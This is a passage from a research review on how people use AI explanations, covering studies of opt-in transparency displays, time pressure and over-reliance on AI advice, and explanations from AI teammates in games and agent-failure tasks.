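|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Students who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

People varied widely around these averages. Some always asked for the fuller display, some never did, and the rest asked for it on roughly 43 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second.

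The researchers made the explanation about as easy to consult as they could. In a real control room, extra information may take time to load or clutter the screen. The researchers spared the students both problems because a pilot study had shown that people were more reluctant than expected to choose the fuller display, and they did not want to add to that reluctance. The students still had to spend time and effort reading it, but this may not have slowed them down overall. In the second experiment, students made correct decisions slightly faster when the researchers gave them the fuller display than when they had only the basic one, so anyone who declined it to save time was probably making a mistake, at least on average.

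Students tended to ask for the fuller display on missions they found harder. In the first experiment, they rated the missions for which they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. In the second, 63 per cent of those who had ever chosen it said afterwards that they had based the choice on difficulty, which is consistent with what students did in the first.

Higher stakes made little difference. The first experiment labelled each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost more of the bonus. Students chose the fuller display on 37 per cent of low-risk missions and 40 per cent of high-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2023 experiment by Loft and colleagues also used money to create risk, and its participants checked the advice more often when the stakes were high, even though checking cost them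 money. This makes it less likely that the students didn't take the risk seriously. People who are worried about a mistake may prefer checking the facts to reading the adviser's account of its own reasoning.

The first experiment could not show whether strange advice prompts people to ask for an explanation, because students chose their display before they saw the advice. In the second experiment, strange advice could prompt a request, but the rate of requests was only four points higher. Other features of the task had also changed, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that suspicious advice led many students to consult the explanation.

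In both experiments, students rejected no more bad advice, and told good advice from bad no more accurately, when they could choose the display than when the researchers chose it. In the first experiment, they reported a higher workload after the block of missions with a choice, even though it was half as long as the block without one. In the second, where workload was measured after every mission, there was no significant difference, so it isn't clear that choosing is tiring in itself. Students in the second experiment also trusted the Recommender more when they had a choice than when they had only the basic display.

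Tatasciore and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that students asked for explanations too rarely, and they seem right to be. Students asked mostly on hard missions, where they would make more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without the fuller display can't show how much it helped. Also, on an easy mission with one dominant score, a student can find the answer on the map and has little reason to read anything else.

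The request rate also varies between experiments. In an older experiment with a simulated aid, reported in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), participants could request transparency as they needed it and did so on 68 per cent of trials. According to the 2025 paper, they decided faster and reported more trust than participants who had to step through all of the information in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. This makes a good case for letting people request information rather than making them read all of it, but it doesn't show that requests are better than a display that is always visible. The 68 per cent rate is higher than the 41 per cent average in the two newer experiments, but the tasks also differed, so the difference has several possible explanations.

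### The case for always showing the reasoning

In the 2025 experiments, the fuller display did unusually poorly even when students had no choice about it. In the first experiment, it raised the hit rate from 88 to 92 per cent and made students more inclined to agree (c went from −0.30 to −0.48), but d′ did not change significantly. This result is close to the hypothetical row in the earlier table. The display appeared to do better in the second experiment, though the overall test for a difference in d′ narrowly missed significance.

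Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. On average, always showing the fuller reasoning raised the hit rate and d′, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and increased trust and usability ratings. For a designer choosing between the two displays, this pooled result is better evidence than one disappointing experiment. It is also a reasonable argument against hiding the reasoning behind a button, since many people won't press it.

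But the pooled results have the same weakness as the 2024 experiment, in that correct rejections did not improve and people became more inclined to agree. The pool also favours transparency slightly more than the wider set of vehicle experiments does. All four of the earlier studies in it favoured the fuller display on d′, so it can't include a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found that more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The task in that experiment may have been too different for the pool, but the result shows that the benefit isn't guaranteed.

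*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews experiments on several kinds of automated aid. In some of them, transparency helped people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Even in the Western Australian task, people caught more mistakes with the fuller display when they had reason to expect them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the simulated aid was. More transparency improved correct rejections when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable.

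Over-trust could explain this, but so could a sensible decision to spend less effort checking an aid that is nearly always right. People's ability to use this information may also depend on how well they control their attention, according to evidence in the 2025 paper *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*.

Students also needed practice to benefit from the fuller display. In the second 2025 experiment, students who saw the two displays in their first block of missions did equally well with either. By the last block, d′ was clearly higher with the fuller display. All the participants were novices, and trained controllers might use the bars quite differently.

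### A short reason that helped and a longer one that didn't

An older series of experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory produced the opposite pattern, with a large improvement in correct rejections. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested a simulated agent called RoboLeader, which advised people in charge of a convoy of three vehicles, two of them uninhabited. When the convoy approached possible danger, the agent suggested a detour. Six of its 18 suggestions were wrong. Operators could usually detect the error by keeping up with messages from their commander, who might have reported that the danger had passed. At the same time, they had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

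In the first experiment, 60 people each worked with one of three versions of the agent. The first version gave only a recommendation, the second added a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the third also gave the age of the information in hours.

| What the agent gave | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust rating (12–84) | Usability rating (8–56) |
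|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 | 46.8 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 | 45.8 |

Adding the reason raised the correct rejection rate from 46 to 81 per cent and barely affected the acceptance of good suggestions. d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.2, calculated from these averages. The reason was a few words long, so operators could read it in about a second and know which danger to check against the commander's messages. The Recommender's bar graphs take much more work to check. That may be why the two sets of results differ, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

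Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think it created ambiguity and that operators, with no rule for deciding whether a four-hour-old report was too old, deferred to the agent. They describe the result as a return of complacency. Heavy cognitive load doesn't explain it well, because overall workload scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and the group with the most information, if anything, felt less hurried than the group with just the reason. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people and individuals differed widely.

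A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the wrong version. Operators made the fewest mistakes with the agent they rated lowest for usability and trust, though the difference in trust was statistically clear only in comparison with the last version. Each operator saw only one version, so none of them could compare versions directly. The lower trust may also have been more accurate, since the agent was wrong a third of the time and operators who could see its reasons were better able to notice this.

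These operators were busy, and they had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, which all of them managed. The simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they could take as long as they liked to read the reason and decide. On average, they decided in about eight seconds.

A second experiment, with 60 new participants, put much more information on the map, including possible dangers on both the detour and the original route. The agent's explanations were also longer, listing each danger and how much weight the agent had given it. This time the explanations made no significant difference. Operators accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions when the agent gave no reasoning, 0.90 when it gave some and 1.50 when it gave the most.

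Operators who saw none of the agent's reasoning already made so few wrong acceptances that explanations could do little to reduce them. But these operators weren't much better at judging the agent than those in the first experiment. They rejected 3.75 of the 12 good suggestions, compared with 0.85 before, and their d′ works out at about 1.5, hardly above the earlier 1.4. Wright notes in a dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), that operators with the fuller map rejected more of the agent's advice however much of its reasoning they saw. Wrong acceptances therefore fell between the two experiments mostly because operators were more willing to reject suggestions.

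## Puzzles, picture searches and review checking against the clock

Vehicle controllers used advice less accurately when researchers cut their time limit from 25 seconds to 12, but accuracy scores couldn't show why. A deadline could affect people who have an explanation available in at least three ways. They might *consult it less*, for example by not pressing the "why" button when they have ten seconds. They might *agree more*, accepting both good and bad recommendations more readily. Or they might *make worse use of what they read*. For example, an operator might read that the agent has ignored the rain but run out of time before working out how the rain changes the route.

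All three can end with the operator accepting bad advice, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting accepted errors. Clicks or eye movements can show whether people consult the explanation less. More agreement shifts bias (c), because people accept more good and bad advice alike, and worse use of the explanation lowers sensitivity (d′). But skipping the explanation can also lower d′, so researchers need to know who read it before they can attribute the drop to poor use.

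### Logic puzzles with two timers

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, the alien has brain fog, a migraine, thirst, bloating and vomiting. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and under another, an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquillisers. Vitamins also fit the rules but account for fewer symptoms, so prescribing them earns half a point instead of the full point for tranquillisers.

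The simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an average score of 0.70. Its explanation named the linking symptom, which in this puzzle was low blood pressure. A participant could check the explanation by finding a single rule.

Some participants had no AI. The "AI-before" group saw the recommendation and explanation together with the puzzle. The "AI-after" group answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle.

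In the main experiment, 316 people each had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. About half had two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but participants could keep working after that. The AI-after group got another 20 seconds to reconsider. People without timers took 76 to 86 seconds per alien, so the 60-second limit put the timed participants under pressure.

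| Assistance | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds, no timers | Seconds, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best. With timers, this rose by 18 percentage points in the AI-before group, which is unlikely to be due to chance. That group also became the fastest. The scores of people with AI help hardly moved, so measuring accuracy alone would not have detected the change.

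Copying the AI was a fairly good strategy for people in a hurry. Those working alone with timers scored 0.51, while someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 0.70. A participant could therefore over-rely on the AI without over-trusting it.

The over-reliance figure may include mistakes that people didn't copy from the AI, since people sometimes make the same mistake on their own. The AI-before group gave no first answer that could be used to check for this. People without AI also made more mistakes under time pressure, so some of the 18 points may be coincidence.

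The other weakness is that an explanation can be correct even when the advice is second-best. Suppose the AI recommends vitamins because the alien has broken bones, which also follow from brain fog. A participant who checks this explanation will find nothing wrong with it, but won't learn from it that tranquillisers would be better. Someone who carefully checked every explanation might therefore reject all the wrong advice and accept all the second-best advice. Their over-reliance rate would be about 50 per cent, which is between the AI-before group's two figures.

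In every group, the explanation was always on the screen next to the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that people agreed more with bad advice under time pressure, but not whether they read fewer explanations.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 159 people found a smaller increase in the AI-before group, from 51 to 56 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and after working with the timers, people kept up the faster pace without them. Experiments that compare the same people with and without a deadline may therefore underestimate the deadline's effect.

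### People who copied and people who didn't

Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes of the main experiment tended to do so in the last ten. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups by over-reliance rate. With or without timers, the group that over-relied less scored higher with AI help than people working alone and higher than the AI. With timers, the group that over-relied more scored higher than people working alone but not clearly higher than the AI.

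Some of this is true by construction, since people who copy fewer mistakes usually score higher. But when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, the result was similar.

Over-reliers and the other participants also benefited from different kinds of help. In the mixed group with timers, over-reliers scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way but were faster when the advice came first. This comparison probably had only about 23 people on each side, and Swaroop and colleagues present it as exploratory.

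They also report that over-reliers answered faster, but the correlations they give (−0.04 and −0.02) are much too weak to be statistically significant with 138 people, so the reporting probably contains a mistake.

It isn't clear why some participants over-relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues suspect a personal trait, but their short personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly, if at all. Participants didn't estimate how reliable the AI was, so they could have over-relied because they trusted it too much, disliked logic puzzles, or wanted to treat more aliens.

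### Fake reviews, penalties and a 30-second bonus

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the pressure and the explanation. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people usually get right only about 55 per cent of the time. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simple, older text classifier, and could then change their answer. The classifier was 86 per cent accurate in testing, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Participants knew the classifier could be wrong but not how often.

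One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw highlights on the words in the review that had influenced the classifier, as identified by a common method called LIME. The third group got a short argument for the verdict, written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had no information about how the classifier had reached its verdict and could argue for either answer, so its text looked like an explanation of the advice but wasn't really one.

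Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The first paid a 50-cent bonus for every right answer, and the second also deducted 80 cents for every wrong one. The third paid the 50 cents only for a right answer given within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

Haduong and Smith calculated how often participants switched answers when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. The table compares these rates under each kind of pressure with the rates under the plain bonus, among participants who had the same explanation.

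| Explanation | Penalty for mistakes | 30-second limit for the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | Took good advice about as often; rejected bad advice less often | Took good advice about as often; rejected bad advice less often |
| Highlighted words | Took good advice more often; rejected bad advice about as often | Did worse on both |
| ChatGPT's prose | Did worse on both | Did worse on both |

The only improvement came from combining highlighted words with a penalty, and it only offset the harm from the highlighting. Under the plain bonus, people shown highlighting took good advice less often than people shown no explanation, and the penalty brought them back to roughly the same level. ChatGPT's prose explanations improved both rates under the plain bonus, perhaps because its arguments for wrong verdicts were less convincing, but either kind of pressure cancelled out this benefit.

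These combinations are suggestive at best. Only about two of a participant's eight reviews under each scheme would have counted towards each rate, because the first answer and the advice both had to be right or wrong in a particular way. In the statistical models, pressure clearly affected overall accuracy but had no clear effect on either rate.

With the timer, both groups with explanations took good advice less often. If people had mainly become more willing to agree with the AI, they would have taken it more often. Haduong and Smith say that the timer made people rely heavily on the AI, and one participant did say they "just went with it" on the timed reviews. But the results fit better with people making worse use of the advice and explanations, or not reading them properly. We can't tell which, because the experiment didn't record what people read.

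Participants may well have skimmed the reviews too. They took an average of 20 seconds on timed reviews, compared with 30 under the plain bonus. The reviews were 45 to 120 words long, so at 240 words a minute the longest would take 30 seconds to read once, not counting the explanation. If people under a deadline have also stopped reading the evidence, a missed error may have little to do with the explanation.

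The penalty made people spend 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, with little effect on accuracy. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment with no deadline, found that people who deliberated longer rejected bad advice more often but also took good advice less often. Extra time may make people more sceptical of advice without making them better at judging it. Or they may take longer because they already doubt the advice.

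### Searching pictures and matching faces

Greinecker's master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (2025), used *Where's Waldo?* pictures as a stand-in for medical images. The 239 online participants chose whether to accept AI suggestions about Waldo being visible or not. Some pictures were easy and others difficult, and half of the decisions had a time limit. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other three also saw the AI's confidence, mock-up highlighting on the picture, or both.

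The time limit led to fewer correct answers and lower confidence. People also followed the suggestions more often and reported more trust in them. This is one of the few deadline experiments in which measured trust and behaviour changed together. It doesn't show that trust caused the extra agreement, because people may say they trust a system to make sense of having followed its suggestions.

The highlighting helped people answer faster, but not more accurately. It made them more likely to follow the AI mostly when the AI correctly said Waldo was there or wrongly said he wasn't. The second case is like a doctor accepting a wrong report that a scan shows no tumour. People can check a claim that Waldo is in a particular place by looking there, but to check that he is nowhere in the picture they have to search all of it, which is the part of the job that a time limit makes hardest.

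Passport officers do a similar visual task while people queue. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether both pictures showed the same person, then saw a facial recognition system's result before giving a final answer. They relied on the system more when they had less time to look.

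The effect may be small. For an honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, Hua (2023) tested 56 students with a simulated system and the same three viewing times. Students changed their answers on 8.2 per cent of trials with two seconds, 6.7 per cent with five and 7.1 per cent with ten. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Relying more on the system could also be sensible in this task. The system in the thesis was right 92.3 per cent of the time, which the students knew, while their own first answers were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Someone who has barely seen two faces has good reason to defer to such a system. The system gave only its verdict, so neither experiment tested explanations.

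The effect of a deadline may also depend on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to look at the problem didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. Once people have given an answer, keeping it takes the least effort, whereas copying the AI's answer is easiest when it is on the screen from the start.

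### Pathologists, contract checkers and programmers

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, doing tasks they had never done before. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts on a routine part of their job, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. About half of the system's estimates were highly accurate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

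To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the earlier influence formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

If an expert first says 20 per cent, the AI says 60 and the expert ends at 40, the result is 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5. Average reliance was higher with the time limit than without it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This measure counts every change as reliance, even one away from the advice, and estimates made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without advice. However, a separate analysis that avoids this problem also found that the AI's estimate had more weight under the time limit, although the experts' own earlier estimates still had slightly more weight than the AI's.

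The researchers also looked for cases in which bad advice had changed a correct judgement. Samples with less than 25 per cent tumour cells are unsuitable for a common DNA test. In about 7 per cent of estimates made with AI, an expert whose earlier estimate was on the correct side of that threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. These cases were no more frequent under the time limit, but the experts' estimates in them were further from the truth. Counting only how many bad recommendations the experts accepted would have missed this effect.

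Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, had people with legal or administrative training check claims about confidentiality agreements. Participants had seven minutes per claim and could choose to see the verdict of an older-generation language model. They scored at least 9.5 points lower than the model on F1, a 100-point scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

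Better explanations might not have closed the gap. People who received feedback after each decision but no explanation were 10.7 points below the model. Highlighting words reduced the gap to 9.6 points, and showing similar cases from the model's training data instead reduced it to 10.0. When the model was wrong, people were right at most 28 per cent of the time.

Everyone in the main experiment had the same time limit, so these results can't be attributed to it. The limit was also not very tight, since people took about three and a half minutes per claim on average. Before they saw any explanation, they could press a button to reveal the model's verdict, and they did so for only 3.3 to 3.8 of their six claims. This is a rare record of how often people consult a model under a time limit, but it covers the model's recommendations, not its explanations. The button also appeared only after a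 delay, and some people may have made up their minds by then.

The newest experiment used current AI tools on a much longer task. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. A language model then used recordings of their work to estimate how many steps each AI-assisted part would have taken without AI. The "offloading score" is the share of steps saved, so someone who took 60 steps instead of an estimated 100 would score 0.40. The average was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four.

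| What programmers did with the AI's output | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Used it directly | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Rejected it | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to test their score, and they assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance. Treating the higher score as strong evidence for that assumption would therefore be circular. However, a simpler count also suggests that reliance increases. AI-assisted steps made up 16.4 per cent of the work when people had one hour and 9.7 per cent when they had four. Using the AI's output directly isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the code may have been fine.

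The programmers' ratings of cognitive load were almost identical, at 3.63 with one hour and 3.56 with four. This suggests that load doesn't explain why they handed more work to the AI, but it could still be the cause, because handing over the work may itself have kept the load down.

### Which effects the designs could detect

| Experiment | Time limit | Less consulting of explanations | More agreement | Worse use of explanations |
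|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds, not enforced | No | Yes | No |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds for a bonus | No | Yes | Partly |
| Greinecker | On half of the decisions | No | Yes | Partly |
| Hua and colleagues | Faces visible for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | No | Yes | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | On half of the images | No | Yes | No |
| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | 7 minutes for everyone | No | No | No |
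| Padmakumar and colleagues | 1 hour or 4 hours | No | Yes | No |

"Partly" means that the experiment compared people with and without explanations, both with and without a deadline, but didn't record whether people read the explanations. More agreement has the best support of the three effects, although several of the experiments that found it didn't test explanations. None of the experiments measured how often people opened an explanation with a deadline and without one. An experimenter could measure this by putting the explanation behind a button, varying the time limit and counting clicks.

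The timings suggest that such an experiment would need to do more than set a limit. People used about 41 of their 60 seconds on the alien puzzles when the advice came first, and 20 of their 30 seconds on the hotel reviews. A ten-word explanation takes two or three seconds to read, so on average they had time for one. A visible clock seems to make people work faster than the limit requires, and they may skip an explanation they had time to read.

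## AI teammates that explain themselves during a shared task

The explanations given to the vehicle controllers and puzzle solvers were about advice they had to judge. An AI agent can also share a job with someone and explain what it is doing while the person works on a different part. Even without a deadline, the person's own work then stops or suffers while they read.

### Building a house in Minecraft

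In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had people build a four-level house in the video game Minecraft with an agent's help. The house had 89 pieces, such as planks, stairs and doors. The agent could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could put them together. They passed materials to each other through a shared chest, and the person could not send the agent instructions.

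The agent was simulated, meaning it followed rules the researchers wrote instead of learning its own. The rules were two small *decision trees*, flowcharts of questions that end in an answer. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that result to choose the agent's next action. In an invented example, the second tree might check whether the person is building, then whether the chest holds enough stone, and end in "collect stone".

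The researchers compared three versions of the agent:

- With *no explanation*, the player could see the agent's view of the game next to their own, as in every version.
- With a *status phrase*, the screen also showed a few words giving the answer the tree had reached.
- With the *decision tree*, the screen showed the whole flowchart, with the current path highlighted.

In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and tested the participants' *situation awareness*, or grasp of what was going on. Human-factors researchers usually divide situation awareness into three levels. The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation.

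| Level | What the questions covered | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the person and agent were doing | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comprehension | What the agent could do and what its decisions depended on | Better | Better |
| Prediction | What the agent would do next | No clear difference | Better |

People therefore learned the most about the agent from the full tree, but they had nothing to do except watch the screen.

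In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 played the game themselves. Each person built the house alone, then with each of the three versions of the agent, which they believed were different agents. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible but set no deadline. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices.

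The novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no clear benefit. The experts took longer with explanations than without them.

Paleja and colleagues combined the novices' and experts' ratings because they were similar. People rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the agent that gave no explanation. A designer relying on these ratings would have had reason to choose the tree. But the experts were slower with the tree, even though they seem to have liked that agent more. The novices also rated the agent with the tree more highly than the one that gave no explanation, although only the phrase had made them faster.

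However, these scales measured how players saw the agent and the teamwork, not how useful they found the explanation. A player could find an agent more intelligent after seeing its flowchart and still think the flowchart got in the way. Paleja and colleagues write that all users found the agent with the tree more trustworthy, but the difference they report comes only from the 15 people whose display left out the agent's inference about what the player was doing.

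### What reading costs someone who is acting

Minecraft players use their eyes, a mouse and a keyboard almost continuously. To read the panel at the bottom of the screen, a player has to look away from the house and usually stops building. The agent keeps working, so the highlighted path may change before the player looks again. The tree that chose the agent's actions also changed over five phases of the build, so a player couldn't learn it once and then ignore the panel.

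In return, a player who knows that the agent is collecting stone can do something else. Whether the explanation saves time overall depends on both amounts:

net time saved = time saved by better coordination − (number of looks × seconds per look)

Suppose a player looks at the panel 30 times while building the house, and each look takes one second to read the phrase or four seconds to follow the tree. These numbers and the savings below are invented.

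| Player | Explanation | Saved by coordination (seconds) | Spent reading (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Phrase | 60 | 30 | 30 seconds faster |
| Novice | Tree | 100 | 120 | 20 seconds slower |
| Expert | Phrase | 15 | 30 | 15 seconds slower |
| Expert | Tree | 25 | 120 | 95 seconds slower |

In this example, the tree saves each player more time than the phrase does, but takes even more time to read. The expert saves little time with either because they had already guessed most of what the agent would do. Paleja and colleagues explain their results similarly. They had designed the agent to be cooperative, and suggest that its behaviour already matched what an experienced player would expect.

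Another result supports this. Experts who saw only the tree or phrase for the agent's own actions finished sooner than experts who saw both trees or both phrases. But the two groups were small and made up of different people, so some of the difference could come from who happened to be in each group.

The researchers didn't record where the players looked, so nobody knows how much the experts read. The moving display may have distracted the experts and slowed them down even if they never read it. They may also have read a little of the tree and played more slowly as a result, for example by waiting for the agent to deliver materials they could have fetched faster themselves.

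It's also unclear whether the players understood the agent as well as the people who had only watched. Paleja and colleagues labelled the versions in the second experiment by the levels of awareness found in the first, but didn't test awareness again, because stopping the game for questions would have interfered with the building. A player too busy to study the tree would have had its drawbacks without its benefits.

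Paleja and colleagues attribute the novices' trouble with the tree to cognitive load. That is plausible, but the players filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each build, and the researchers don't report a significant difference in workload. The evidence for overload is therefore mostly the building times, which could also be longer because the novices spent time reading the tree.

### Showing players what the agent had inferred

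If reading time were the only problem, explanations of a teammate's behaviour should help people when reading them doesn't hurt their score. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, came close to testing this with an online game scored by the number of moves, so taking longer over a move didn't reduce the score.

The player controls a worker who has to reach one of several numbered stations. A simple AI agent, the fetcher, has to bring the right tool to that station, but must infer which station it is from the worker's moves. It starts with a probability for each station. When the worker steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. Once one station's probability passes 95 per cent, the fetcher heads for the matching tool.

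With four equally likely stations, one step away from three of them raises the probability of the fourth from 25 to 87 per cent:

0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.87

A second such step raises it to 99 per cent, and the agent sets off. A good player therefore chooses a route that is short but makes the goal obvious early.

The final data covered 279 people in three groups. One group never saw which stations the agent considered possible, another always saw this, and the third could press a button to see it. Everyone played four layouts of increasing difficulty, three times each.

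According to the paper's subtitle, sharing this information "boosts collaboration perception, not performance". The claim that it doesn't boost performance is well supported, since the three groups needed almost the same number of moves and took almost the same time. Their workload ratings didn't differ significantly either.

The evidence for the first half of the claim is much weaker, because the groups' satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly. It comes from written answers to open questions. The researchers had ChatGPT sort these into themes, and then one of them checked the results. Among people without the display, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the agent. Among those who always saw it, 49 per cent described deliberately trying to influence what the agent did. In the group with the button, 40 per cent described understanding the agent's logic in ambiguous situations, but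 45 per cent complained that it was inefficient or unresponsive.

These answers suggest that the display changed how some people thought about the game. They are weak evidence that people felt better about the collaboration, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to look for differences between the groups and report no test of whether those differences could be due to chance. Amitai and colleagues also write that people with access to the information felt more satisfied, but the satisfaction scores don't show this. On the measures tested statistically, ratings and behaviour agree, since neither changed.

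Amitai and colleagues suggest that reading the display may have briefly overloaded players in a way that an average workload score would not show. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that players may have learned little from the display that they couldn't find out by playing. They could see the agent moving, and they had three attempts at each layout to learn how it reacted. Across the three groups, 65 per cent described the agent as responding to the worker's direction, so most had worked out the main rule, with or without the display.

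How often people pressed the button also did not correlate with their satisfaction or performance. A person who pressed it often may have been curious or may have been struggling with the layout, so a simple correlation is weak evidence of whether the information helped. In an earlier pilot, one participant saved the button for moments when it seemed necessary, although there was no penalty for pressing it. Someone like that would press it rarely but might still value having it.

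### Working out why an agent failed

Explanations of an agent's behaviour can help a great deal when a person's job is to understand it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), people watched a video of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game world and had to find out why. The recipes used strange ingredients such as lava, so common sense was little help.

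Singh and colleagues had trained the agent by reinforcement learning in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent would make mistakes. The agent's *world model*, the part that predicts what will happen after an action, can show what would have happened if the agent had done the right thing, but it can't explain why the agent did something else. They therefore trained a second model that works backwards. Given an action and its result, it generates a picture of what the world should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action. If the picture has a table where the real kitchen has none, the missing table probably caused the mistake.

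All 70 participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. A randomly chosen 37 also saw the generated picture next to each snapshot. Everyone then picked one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Right with explanation | Right without |
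|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People with the explanation were also more satisfied and reported more trust and a lower workload. They took an average of 3.55 minutes per failure, compared with 3.68 minutes for people without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These times include watching the video and writing a short justification, so a few extra seconds spent on the pictures would be hard to detect.

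This is the clearest case so far of ratings and performance agreeing, but the test was very favourable. The explanation nearly gave people the answer, since they could find the altered object by comparing two pictures. The agent had already finished, so participants had nothing else to attend to. Singh and colleagues report no deadline. They hope such explanations will let people without technical training steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but participants in this experiment only had to name the cause.

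The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. The agent went wrong in every video, so nothing in the videos justified rating its reliability highly. One trust question was about how wary people were of "the tool", and some may have rated the error reports instead of the agent. Higher trust would then be reasonable, because the reports with pictures were better.

### Finding faults on a spacecraft

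Astronauts on a long mission may have to deal with a failing life-support system without quick help from Earth. Daphne-AT is an AI assistant for this job. According to Texas A&M University, whose researchers work on it, it monitors the spacecraft's readings, raises an alert if a reading such as the oxygen level leaves its normal range, suggests possible causes, and supplies the repair procedure.

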